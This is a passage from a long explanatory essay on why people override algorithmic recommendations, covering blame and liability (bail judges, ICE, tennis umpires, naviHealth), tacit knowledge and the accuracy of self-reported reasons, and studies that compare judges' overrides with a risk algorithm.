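The penalty leads her to detain him when she would otherwise release him, even though her opinion of him is the same. It changes her decision only for defendants she puts between about 17% and 25%. She would release a defendant she puts at 10% and detain one she puts at 40% with or without the penalty.

McLaughlin and Spiess count the penalty as a loss to the judge but not to society. By their measure, detaining this defendant is a bad decision because the expected loss to society is 0.8, compared with 0.6 if he were released.

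A judge could also face a penalty for wrongly detaining someone the algorithm recommended releasing, which would raise her threshold. If the penalty were 1, she would release anyone below 40%. McLaughlin and Spiess expect this penalty to be weaker in practice, because wrongful detentions are rarely discovered. Similarly, a doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer but is unlikely to face a malpractice suit.

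The penalty can come from outside, through audits, lawsuits or bad publicity, and experiments with mock jurors suggest that many people would impose one. But McLaughlin and Spiess show that the same behaviour can arise without any outside observer. According to prospect theory, a standard account of how people make risky choices, people compare results with a reference point and give losses more weight than equal gains. If the recommendation sets the reference point, a judge who gives losses about 1.67 times the weight of gains will have the same threshold of 1/6. Researchers can't tell from her decisions alone whether she fears an outside penalty or her own regret, which makes every real-world study of the subject harder to interpret.

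### How private information is lost

A judge might question two defendants whom the algorithm recommends detaining, and estimate the risk at 20% for one and 60% for the other. Without the penalty she would release the first and detain the second, but with it she detains both. What she learned from questioning them then has no effect on her decisions, and the file does not record it.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as the penalty grows, people follow recommendations at least as often and the average quality of their decisions never improves. If the penalty is extremely large, the judge departs from the recommendation only when she is practically certain it is wrong. Giving her a recommendation can then be worse than giving her none, especially if she knows much more than the algorithm. Without a penalty, advice that she interprets correctly can't make her decisions worse on average, because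 she is free to ignore it.

The proof assumes that the judge and the algorithm's designer agree on how bad each of the two mistakes is, apart from any blame. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that if the judge is much too harsh to begin with, pressure to follow lenient recommendations could improve her decisions enough to outweigh the lost information. Whether it does depends on the judge, the algorithm and who decides what counts as "too harsh".

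### Withholding a recommendation

If judges are afraid to release people against an algorithm's advice, one remedy is for the algorithm to recommend detention less often. McLaughlin and Spiess show that the best cut-off for a recommendation generally differs from the best cut-off for an algorithm that makes the decision itself. When only releases against advice carry a penalty, and the penalty is fairly small, the algorithm should recommend detention in fewer cases as the penalty increases.

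Another remedy is to have the algorithm output "don't know" when its prediction is uncertain. The judge then has no recommendation to defy, so her threshold returns to 1/4 and she can release the defendant whose risk she estimates at 20%. She also learns that the algorithm rated the case as borderline, which a choice between "detain" and "release" would have hidden. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, provided "don't know" carries no penalty, some version of this system does at least as well, on average, as the judge alone or the algorithm alone. They cite a sepsis prediction tool that its designers trained to give this kind of answer.

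The idea is harder to apply to tools that display only a risk score, because a doctor may treat a high score as a recommendation. The software could hide scores in the uncertain middle range, but this removes information, so a doctor who felt no penalty would make worse decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess show that hiding some scores can still be worthwhile for a doctor who does feel a penalty. In one of their examples, hiding a narrow band of scores near the threshold removes the pressure, and this benefit outweighs the harm of losing the information.

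In practice, it is hard to withhold a score without influencing the decision. McLaughlin and Spiess note that people may read a missing score as a sign of particularly high or low risk. The software might also store the hidden score. If a patient died, a lawyer could then produce it, and the doctor would have to answer for a score she never saw.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

New tools usually introduce predictions and recommendations together, so it is hard to tell which caused any change in decisions. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies an exception in Kentucky, where officials were using a checklist to score defendants from 0 to 24 before recommendations were introduced. A pending case added 7 points, for example, and a previous felony conviction added 1. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. A pretrial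 officer described each case to a judge by phone and could mention the risk level but not the score. The judge then set bail within a few minutes.

In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. Albright calls this lenient bail. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the scoring. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

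The law recommended much more leniency than judges had been showing. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32%. To match the judges' existing practice, the state would have had to set the cut-off at a score of about 4 instead of 14. The recommendation therefore reflected a political choice about how many people to release, which the risk scores could not determine.

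If recommendations influence judges only through the information they contain, the law should have had little effect, because the risk levels were already available. If following a recommendation also makes a mistake less damaging for the judge, lenient bail should have become more common in the cases the law covered. In the worked example, suppose the legislature's backing reduces the judge's loss for a wrongful release from 3 to 2. Her threshold then rises from 1/4 to 1/3, and she releases some defendants she would have detained before.

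Albright tested this on about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. One difference-in-differences design compared changes in bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants with changes for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. The high-risk group indicates roughly what would have happened to the others without the law. Relative to that group, lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points from a starting rate of 31%, an increase of about 50%.

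The other design focused on the cut-off. Defendants with a score of 13 received a recommendation for lenient bail and those with a score of 14 did not, although their predicted risks were nearly the same. After the law took effect, the rate of lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points higher at 13 than at 14. Part of this gap had other causes, because defendants with a 13 were also labeled "moderate" instead of "high", and those with a 14 were more likely to have a previous felony conviction. Those differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points, or roughly 40% of the 16% rate among defendants with a score of 14.

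Even 40% may be too high, because the law also made judges consider the risk levels, which had been optional, so the information was new in some cases. To estimate how many, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The label made a difference of 7.9 points there before the law and 9.9 points afterwards, which suggests that judges had already been using risk levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself had an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of 30–40% for cases close to the cut-off. The 50% figure covers all low- and moderate-risk cases and doesn't include this correction.

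Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had a score of zero. A judge hardly needs a label to see that someone with no record and a minor charge is low risk, but lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points in these cases, from 66%.

This is good evidence that recommendations can change decisions through more than the information they provide, although the records cover less than three months before the law. The evidence that judges were responding to reduced liability is much weaker. Albright told McKay that after the law, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". That is plausible, but the study did not measure what judges feared. The same increase could have occurred if judges felt a duty to do what the legislature wanted, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason.

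We also learn more from Kentucky about the comfort of following lenient advice than about the fear of defying harsh advice. Albright's evidence of that fear is anecdotal. In one case, a Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for removal over the low bail set for a man who later committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

### When the option to release disappears

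In 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made almost the opposite change, altering its risk-assessment tool so that it never recommended release. Until then, the tool could recommend detaining someone, releasing them or referring the case to a supervisor.

In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) compared decisions before and after the sudden change that stopped the tool from recommending release for anyone. Releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Officers followed recommendations to detain only slightly less often than before. An officer whose own judgement had stayed the same would presumably have needed to override the tool more often.

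Supervisors also became more likely to reverse an officer's decision to release someone against the recommendation. A reversal came immediately, whether or not the release led to harm, and officers may have stopped ordering releases they expected supervisors to reverse. But Albright points out that the tool's predictions changed at the same time as its recommendations, so the fall in releases can't be attributed to the missing recommendation alone.

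### Tennis umpires under review

Starting in 2006, tennis tournaments let players challenge line calls using Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 mm. Officials make their calls before seeing Hawk-Eye's result, so they never override a recommendation, but they know that a challenge may expose their mistake to a full stadium seconds later. A screen shows where the ball landed, and a wrong call is reversed on the spot.

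*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares 109 men's singles matches played before players could challenge calls with 589 played after. Hawk-Eye recorded where the balls landed in both periods, so the researchers could check the officials' original calls even when no player challenged them.

With review, the officials became more willing to call close balls in. When a ball landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points from about 25%. When a ball landed up to 20 mm inside the line, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points.

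The likely explanation is that a wrong "out" call is more awkward to correct than a wrong "in" call. If officials wrongly call a ball in during a rally, the replay settles who won the point. A wrong "out" call stops a rally that should have continued, so the umpire must decide whether to have the point played again or award it to someone, and players can dispute that decision too.

The wish to avoid being overturned does not fully explain the officials' calls. Among mistakes within 100 mm of the line, review corrected 34% of wrong "in" calls but only 22% of wrong "out" calls, so an official trying to minimize reversals would probably have called fewer balls in. Within matches, officials tended to shift their calls away from the kind of mistake a review had just exposed, especially after a wrong "out" call.

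The tournaments with and without review were not identical, which weakens the case that review caused the change. When Almog and colleagues looked only at tournaments held under both conditions, the shift was smaller and no longer statistically significant. A senior official told them that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in, but they still could not separate the effect of embarrassment from other explanations, such as officials learning from the replays.

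It is less clear whether officials became more accurate overall. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (2024), reported that their mistake rate had fallen. The November 2026 version reports a fall of 1.1 percentage points for balls within 100 mm of the line, which is not statistically significant. An organisation that tracked only the total number of mistakes could easily miss a similar shift from one type of mistake to another, such as judges making fewer wrongful releases but more wrongful detentions.

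### Pressure from an employer

The judges and umpires had to guess how others would react, but an employer can penalize overrides directly. One allegation against naviHealth, a subsidiary of the US insurer UnitedHealth Group, is that it did so. NaviHealth managed care for people with Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of public health insurance for older Americans. Its software, nH Predict, estimated how long patients would need to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation facility.

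In November 2023, the estates of two patients filed a proposed class action in a federal court in Minnesota. They alleged that the company used these predictions to cut off care that doctors considered necessary, and that it disciplined or fired employees who departed from the predictions. UnitedHealth replied that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions. It said those decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

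In February 2025, the court dismissed most of the claims but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case takes the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, so this ruling did not establish that naviHealth had punished anyone for an override.

If the allegation is correct, the employees faced harsher pressure than the judge, whose penalty applied only if the release went wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a fixed penalty for any departure from the recommendation, including one that turns out well. With a fixed penalty above 1, the judge in the worked example would detain a defendant she knew to be harmless. An employee facing dismissal might likewise end a patient's stay on the predicted day even if certain the patient needed longer.

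### Radiologists who got used to overriding

The fear of overriding an algorithm may fade with practice. For *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, Steel, Duncan and colleagues (2026) interviewed staff at NHS hospitals in and around Glasgow before the hospitals introduced software that flags chest X-rays for possible lung cancer, and again at least five months afterwards. Eight radiologists took part in the first round and seven in the second.

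Before the software arrived, liability was the main ethical and legal concern. Some radiologists were slightly wary of disagreeing with it at first, but they soon became comfortable doing so and came to think liability would be no more of a problem than before. They could see the patient's history and earlier images, while the software assessed each X-ray in isolation.

The radiologists also had plenty of practice at overriding the software, because it flagged many harmless X-rays. One said that its findings were not significant "90 odd percent of the time", and three had no confidence in its ability to detect signs of lung cancer. In the experiment with jurors and auditors, overriding an unreliable aid carried almost no penalty, so these radiologists may have been right not to worry about blame. A tool that was nearly always correct might be much harder to override.

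The flags still affected their work. One radiologist estimated that checking them cut the X-rays reported in a week from 1,500 to 1,400. Another asked for a second opinion on some young patients' scans only because the software had flagged them as abnormal. Radiologists who feel free to disagree with the software can still hesitate to do so, though in this case the hesitation may have been sensible caution.

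The study was small and relied on volunteers, and only one of the staff who refused to use the software took part. It recorded how radiologists felt about overriding the software but not how often they did it, and it can't show whether they would stay confident if they faced a lawsuit.

Concern about reputation can even push people away from a recommendation. Almog and colleagues cite an experiment in which workers used AI less, and performed worse, when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it. Wanting to look competent may give a professional a reason to override a recommendation, whatever the facts of the case.

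### When only one option is left

An organisation could remove the temptation to follow bad advice, or to reject good advice, by leaving people no real choice. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects people's sense of responsibility. In the study, 274 people watched videos of ten flights by a delivery drone. Each flight ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and the participant had seven seconds to choose what the drone should do. The screen always displayed six actions, but a simulated AI blocked any it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could select all six actions, four, two or one. They could also reject every action.

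The drone crashed on the last flight whatever participants chose. Those with one available action felt less morally responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt they had less influence over the crash and understood less about it. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly, so having one alternative may be enough to preserve a sense of responsibility.

On the first nine flights, the AI always left the correct action available. Participants with only one action unsurprisingly made better decisions than everyone else, since that action was the correct one. Reducing the choice from six actions to two did not detectably improve decisions. In this task, restricting people's choices improved safety only when it also reduced their sense of responsibility.

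The participants were not trained drone operators, and they rated their own responsibility instead of facing blame from others. Nobody could get hurt. An employer or a court might still hold an operator responsible for pressing the only available button, since the operator could technically have refused. In the experiment, participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions, and refusing would not have saved the drone.

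## Why some human reasons are not written down

Fear of blame can change a decision, and it can also keep the reason for it out of the file. But a radiologist who doesn't fear blame may still not record her reason, and what her hospital can do about that depends on why. She may have had no time or nowhere to write it, or the form may not have had an option that matched it. She may have been unable to describe her reason, or had grounds for keeping it to herself.

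### Four kinds of missing reason

The phone call about the older scan is the simplest case. The radiologist could have given her reason in one line ("same spot on a scan from two years ago"), but it was half past two in the morning, other scans were waiting, and IHE's assessment template has no field for a reason. The hospital can fix this by giving her a field to type or dictate into and enough time to use it.

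A reason can also go unrecorded because the form has no place for it. Many systems use reason codes, which are standard explanations that a person picks from a list when overriding a recommendation. Suppose software predicts that a patient can leave a nursing home on Friday, but her case manager extends the stay because the lift in her building is broken and she lives on the fourth floor. The list offers "new symptoms", "slow recovery" and "family request". The case manager could state the real reason in a few words, but none of the codes fits. A free-text field next to the codes would help, especially if someone reads the entries and adds codes for recurring reasons. Adding codes in advance wouldn't be enough, because there are too many unusual reasons to list.

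Some people can't state their reasons even when they have the space and time to do so. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. When researchers asked how, the nurses at first couldn't say. The researchers then held structured interviews about specific incidents and identified a range of cues. Some had not appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A follow-up project confirmed the findings at a second hospital and turned them into a training programme.

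A patient interviewer can help people put unwritten reasons into words, but this works better for a skill than for a single decision, because nobody will interview a nurse for an hour about every alarm she overrides. Once researchers have named the cues behind the skill, other nurses can write them down when they override an alarm.

Finally, a person may have good grounds for not writing down a reason they could state. Suppose an algorithm recommends discharging a man from hospital, but his psychiatrist keeps him there because his sister has said in confidence that he is hoarding pills. If he can read his notes, writing this down would reveal her as the source. A restricted part of the record would let the psychiatrist document the reason without showing it to the patient.

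Other reasons are risky to write down. Admitting distrust of the software would look bad in court, and admitting a wish to go home would look even worse. Hospitals could encourage candour by keeping quality-review notes separate from disciplinary files, but few people will ever volunteer that they were in a hurry or disliked the patient. Reviewers are more likely to find such motives by looking for patterns across many decisions.

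### Knowledge without words

Philosophers have written most about the nurses' difficulty. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the claim that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." Its first examples are riding a bicycle and swimming. A cyclist can ride well with no idea, or a completely wrong idea, of how she keeps her balance.

Recognition works in a similar way. Any description of a friend's face would fit millions of other people, yet we can pick him out at a glance. Polanyi mentions Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union. Fuchs hesitated when investigators showed him photographs of a suspected accomplice, and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking. Polanyi thinks medical diagnosis is a skill of this kind, which students learn at the bedside because a textbook's list of symptoms is useless until they can apply it.

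Polanyi's explanation is that we rely on details while attending to the whole they make up. A radiologist relies on a spot's brightness, edges and position to see it as a calcification. She can turn her attention to those details and name some of them, but Polanyi argues that she can never make all of her knowledge explicit. A list of details leaves out the skill of combining them, and any definition eventually depends on pointing at examples and hoping that the other person understands.

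On Polanyi's account, a record of the radiologist's reasons could be useful but never complete. His account also suggests that pointing may work better than describing. She could mark the spot and attach images of two similar calcifications. Another radiologist would probably see the resemblance, though a juror might not.

Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argues against the idea that people act intelligently only when they first consider the right rules. He imagines a clever chess player who tells a weak opponent every maxim she can think of. The opponent could memorise them all and still play badly, because he can't see which one applies to the position in front of him. A further rule about when to apply the maxims wouldn't help, since he would have to know how to apply that rule too, and so on for ever.

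Ryle says it is always possible "in principle, if not in practice" to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, but the explanation doesn't transfer the skill, and the person need not have gone through it before acting. If an investigator asks the radiologist what she was thinking at 02:31, she may therefore give a sensible argument that she never ran through at the time. That argument could still be a good account of why she is usually right about such spots, but it may not fit this particular spot.

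The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, calls them relational, somatic and collective:

- **Relational** knowledge is unspoken for no deep reason. Someone is keeping a secret, or doesn't realise what the other person needs to know.
- **Somatic** knowledge is what our bodies can do without our being able to say how, such as balancing on a bicycle.
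- **Collective** knowledge belongs to a society, such as the rules of a language or the conventions that let a cyclist ride in traffic.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins says that relational and somatic knowledge can be made explicit in principle, but collective knowledge can't, "as far as we can foresee". He allows that some genius may prove him wrong. In his example, machines can do much of a master baker's work, but they can't judge how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable, because that depends on what other people will accept.

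Knowledge of the older scan, the broken lift and the sister's phone call is relational. It counts as tacit only in Collins's broad sense, since anyone who had it could put it into words. The radiologist's eye for calcium seems closest to somatic knowledge, so Collins would be more optimistic than Polanyi that it could one day be fully explained. But the radiologist's sense of whether a faint abnormality is worth mentioning depends partly on collective knowledge of what her colleagues and the doctors who read her reports expect.

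Collins also notes that the three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to the person who has them. A professional who says "I just know" may therefore be leaving out something easy to state, so it is worth asking a few more questions before concluding that the reason cannot be put into words.

### The professor's broken leg

The best-known argument for letting people override a formula involves a reason that anyone could write down. In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined an equation that gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. If we then learned that the professor had just broken his leg, any sensible person would abandon the prediction. The equation leaves out broken legs because they are so rare that none occurred in the data used to build it.

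The broken lift is a broken leg in this sense, and so is the older scan if the software had no access to it. A reviewer can check private information of this kind, and it is the strongest reason a person can have for an override.

However, in a 1989 article with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, Meehl warned that clinicians who are free to depart from a statistical prediction find too many exceptions and introduce more errors than they correct.

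Suppose the equation predicts a cinema trip on 1,000 evenings and is wrong on 100 of them, five because of a broken leg or something as decisive. A friend who overrides it only on those five evenings cuts the errors to 95. If the friend also overrides it on 50 evenings because the professor seemed tired, and tiredness makes no difference to whether he goes, about 45 of those overrides will be wrong and five right. The total rises to about 135 errors, compared with 100 if the friend had never overridden the equation.

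Tiredness might make some difference, but if it lowers the chance of a cinema trip from 90% to 80%, the friend should still predict that the professor will go. When the two kinds of error are equally bad, a reason for overriding has to bring the chance below 50%, and many true and relevant facts don't lower it nearly that far.

The evidence that people overestimate their exceptions is partly indirect. Meehl's 1954 book reviewed about 20 studies that compared human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with simple statistical models. Kahneman and Klein report that the models were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. A later review of 136 studies found that algorithms did better in 63 and people in eight, with no difference in 65. These studies compared people with formulas and didn't test what happens when people can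 correct a formula, but they do show that extra information often fails to help the person who has it.

One reason is that people's judgements are inconsistent. In a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements and tested it on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. A model of a clinician contains no knowledge beyond the clinician's, but it always gives the same answer to the same case.

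A written reason lets a reviewer distinguish an override based on a specific fact, such as "broken leg", from one based on an impression, such as "seemed tired". Without written reasons, a hospital needs many cases and a statistical test to find out whether its staff's overrides reflect information the algorithm lacks.

### When an intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career demonstrating flaws in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions often worked. They expected to disagree but agreed on most of the substance. Both accept Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as simply recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings the answer to mind from memory.

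If that is right, an intuition can be skilled only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues, even if nobody can name them, and the person has had a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, so an experienced fire commander may well have learned to notice it. Share prices give no such sign before they move, because any public information that predicted the move would already have changed the price.

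Experience without good feedback can make things worse. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease.

Confidence in an intuition doesn't show that it is reliable. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he went on feeling sure. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people can't tell from how an intuition feels whether it comes from skill or from a misleading mental shortcut.

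Professions differ in how much feedback they get on overrides. A bail judge gets feedback only on the people she releases. Kahneman and Klein, drawing on an earlier review, also list court judges among the occupations whose experienced members perform poorly. Radiologists get better feedback, at least when a later scan or operation shows whether they were right, but they may never hear about a patient who collapses and goes to a different hospital.

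Trusting or distrusting a whole profession would be a mistake, though. Nurses, physicians and auditors appear both on that list and on the list of occupations with real expertise, because they are good at some of their tasks and bad at others. A family doctor may be an excellent diagnostician, but statistical methods predict suicide attempts much better than clinicians do. The doctor's sense, after talking to a patient, that the danger of suicide is not acute therefore probably deserves less weight than the same doctor's feeling that a child looks seriously ill.

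### Sincere reasons can be wrong

Even when someone writes down a reason, it may not be what led to their decision. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) gives the classic evidence. In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

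People also believe that something influenced them when it didn't. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from the novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage describing a baby's messy crib. The passage had no detectable effect on how moving the students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted that it would have much the same effect.

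That last result supports Nisbett and Wilson's explanation that people asked for their reasons work out what would plausibly cause such a response, as an outsider might, rather than finding the reasons by looking inward. On this account, people's answers will be right when the real influence is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise.

A radiologist might dismiss an algorithm's flag because the previous twelve were false alarms, then sincerely write "calcification" as her reason. Her note would mislead a reviewer about why she made the decision.

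Critics have disputed Nisbett and Wilson's argument for decades. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite the stocking study as evidence against introspection confuse a decision process with its causes. On this view, a shopper might correctly report that she compared the stockings and thought the last pair felt best, without knowing that its position was the reason. This partly defends introspection, but an investigator usually wants to know the causes as well. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) challenges the wider case for such influences. According to Dewey's *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, Newell and Shanks's later book argues that much of the evidence fails to replicate.

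The most substantial recent evidence is more favourable to self-report. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people in total. In the main task, participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films that differed on nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices and, for each person, correlated them with the reported weights. The correlation, where 1 would be a perfect match, averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films.

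About half the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding these people lowered the averages only slightly. The participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices, so they apparently weren't just guessing from their own behaviour. They were less accurate in reporting how they had turned the weights into a choice.

These findings can be reconciled with the stocking study. The nine attributes were on the screen, so they were the kind of noticeable, plausible influences that Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report correctly. A judge who overrides a recommendation after weighing a defendant's age, job and record can probably give a fair account of what mattered to her in general, but she may not be able to say whether the time of day also influenced her. Morris and colleagues measured accuracy over 100 similar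 choices, while an investigator typically asks about one.

### Whether giving reasons spoils the decision

Requiring people to give reasons might also change their decisions. In the first experiment in *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 college students rated strawberry jams. They tasted five, and half of them wrote down why they liked or disliked each one before giving their ratings (*What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, The MIT Press Reader). The students who wrote down reasons agreed less with expert tasters than those who only rated the jams.

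In the second experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices were further from expert opinion than those of students who did neither.

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) suggest that people often form satisfactory preferences when left alone, and that thinking about reasons can shift those preferences towards whatever reason comes to mind. They accept that a changed attitude isn't necessarily worse and might be better informed.

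It is unclear how much of this applies in a hospital. The jam experiment was small, and disagreeing with experts about jam is hardly an error, whereas a radiologist can be wrong about whether a spot on a scan is blood. Radiologists also have a trained vocabulary for what they see, which most students lack for jam. I don't expect a one-line note to ruin a diagnosis, but asking for reasons may still do some harm.

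The students wrote their reasons before giving their ratings, and that order may matter. If so, a hospital could reduce the risk by having the radiologist commit to her reading before she explains it. But her explanation would then be more likely to be a justification of a decision she had already made.

### "I just knew"

A reviewer cannot safely infer from an unexplained override either that the person had expert intuition, as the neonatal nurses did, or that they were guessing. Kahneman and Klein say that skilled people are often unaware of the cues that guide them, and that unskilled people are even less likely to know where their judgements come from. Being unable to explain a judgement is therefore common in both groups, and is at best weak evidence against skill.

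A fluent explanation isn't enough either, since the shoppers easily explained why one of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. If the radiologist can say only that the spot looked like calcium, her hospital would learn more from how often she has been right about similar spots. To work that out, it would need a record of the flags she dismissed and what happened to those patients.

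## Testing whether overrides improve decisions

A hospital that kept such a record could follow up the patients and count how often the radiologist was right. Many organisations can't check overrides this way, because the decision determines which outcomes they see. An employer doesn't find out how a rejected applicant would have done the job, and a bail court has the same problem with the defendants it detains.

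### The outcomes nobody sees

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants before trial. A judge releases 80 of them and overrides the recommendation for the other 20. Eight of the 80 miss a court date or get arrested again, a misconduct rate of 10%.

Whether the overrides helped depends on how many of the 20 people in jail would have got into trouble if released. If two would have, they were no riskier than the rest, and following the algorithm would also have produced a rate of 10%. If ten would have, following the algorithm would have produced a rate of 18%, and the judge prevented a good deal of harm.

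We learn little by guessing at the missing outcomes. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The researchers tried assuming that every detained defendant would have behaved well, and then that every one would have got into trouble. Depending on the assumption, the share of judges who did worse than the city's algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%.

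### Bail judges compared with an algorithm

The city's algorithm scores defendants on their age, criminal record and current charges, and it recommended detention in about 16% of the 37,855 cases in the study. Judges overrode 54% of those recommendations, and 12% of the recommendations to release. The algorithm still influenced judges, whose release rates dropped sharply at the score where the recommendation switched to detention. Recommendations also changed bail decisions in Albright's study of Kentucky.

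A fair test first has to account for how strict each judge is. A judge who releases only the safest-looking half of defendants will probably see less misconduct among them than a judge who releases nearly everyone, even if the strict judge is worse at predicting misconduct. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred had the court released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does, and overrides it only because she is stricter than its designers, performs exactly as well as the algorithm in this comparison.

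The estimate still depends on people whom the algorithm would have released but the judge detained. To estimate how those people would have behaved, Angelova and colleagues used the way the court assigns judges. About 60 judges work rotating shifts, so chance largely determines which judge a defendant gets, and all the judges see much the same mix of people. Some judges release almost everyone whose score is below a given cut-off, so the misconduct rate among those they release must be close to the rate for everyone below that cut-off, including people a stricter judge would have detained.

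For each cut-off, Angelova and colleagues plotted the judges' release rates against their misconduct rates, fitted a straight line and read off its value at a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone were released. For all defendants together, that estimate was 14.7%. The misconduct rate among defendants the judges released was 15.9%, so the judges had released people who were slightly riskier than average. Releasing everyone, rather than the 83% whom judges released, would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants but raised the number committing misconduct from about 13 to about 15 in every 100 defendants.

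On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% did worse than if they had released people at random, but this figure is much less certain, with a margin of error from roughly 40% to 97%. It is also more surprising, because a judge who knew nothing would do as well as random release, so a judge who does worse must be responding to misleading signals.

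Judges' poor results on this test don't seem to come from caring about something it doesn't measure. The law in this city lets them consider only the risk of misconduct. Some may worry more about violence than about missed court dates, but the results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only new violent crimes. Leniency toward some kinds of defendant doesn't seem to explain the results either. When the researchers divided defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group.

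The straight line is an assumption too. Angelova and colleagues tested how much it matters by extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge, then assuming the best and the worst about everyone still detained. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm, so the main finding doesn't depend much on the line.

### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges, and the defendants in both groups' overrides looked similar on the factors the algorithm used. A court therefore couldn't find its best judges by counting overrides. Experience, gender, political affiliation and legal training didn't predict who did well either. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, and no other background predicted performance.

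Angelova and colleagues then built models that predicted the judges' decisions from information the algorithm also had. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, as the clinicians in Goldberg's 1970 study had, while the better judges outperformed theirs. Since both models used the same information in much the same way, the difference probably came from private information, which the better judges used well and the weaker ones used badly.

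Most of that information was in a written report. Judges in this city usually decide before the hearing, which takes place by video and lasts less than five minutes. Besides the risk scores, the report contains details the algorithm ignores. The weaker judges were harsher than the better ones on defendants with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, though these details did little to predict misconduct. They were more lenient when a court officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, which did predict misconduct.

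Weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. Occasionally a judge hears the case of someone arrested for murder, rape or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Such a case has almost no bearing on the next defendant, and usually a different judge had ordered the release. Yet over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. A judge affected in this way would probably give a sincere reason that didn't mention the earlier case.

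In a survey, the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race when setting money bail. The better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford. A court could ask judges to record these three factors, or add them to the algorithm.

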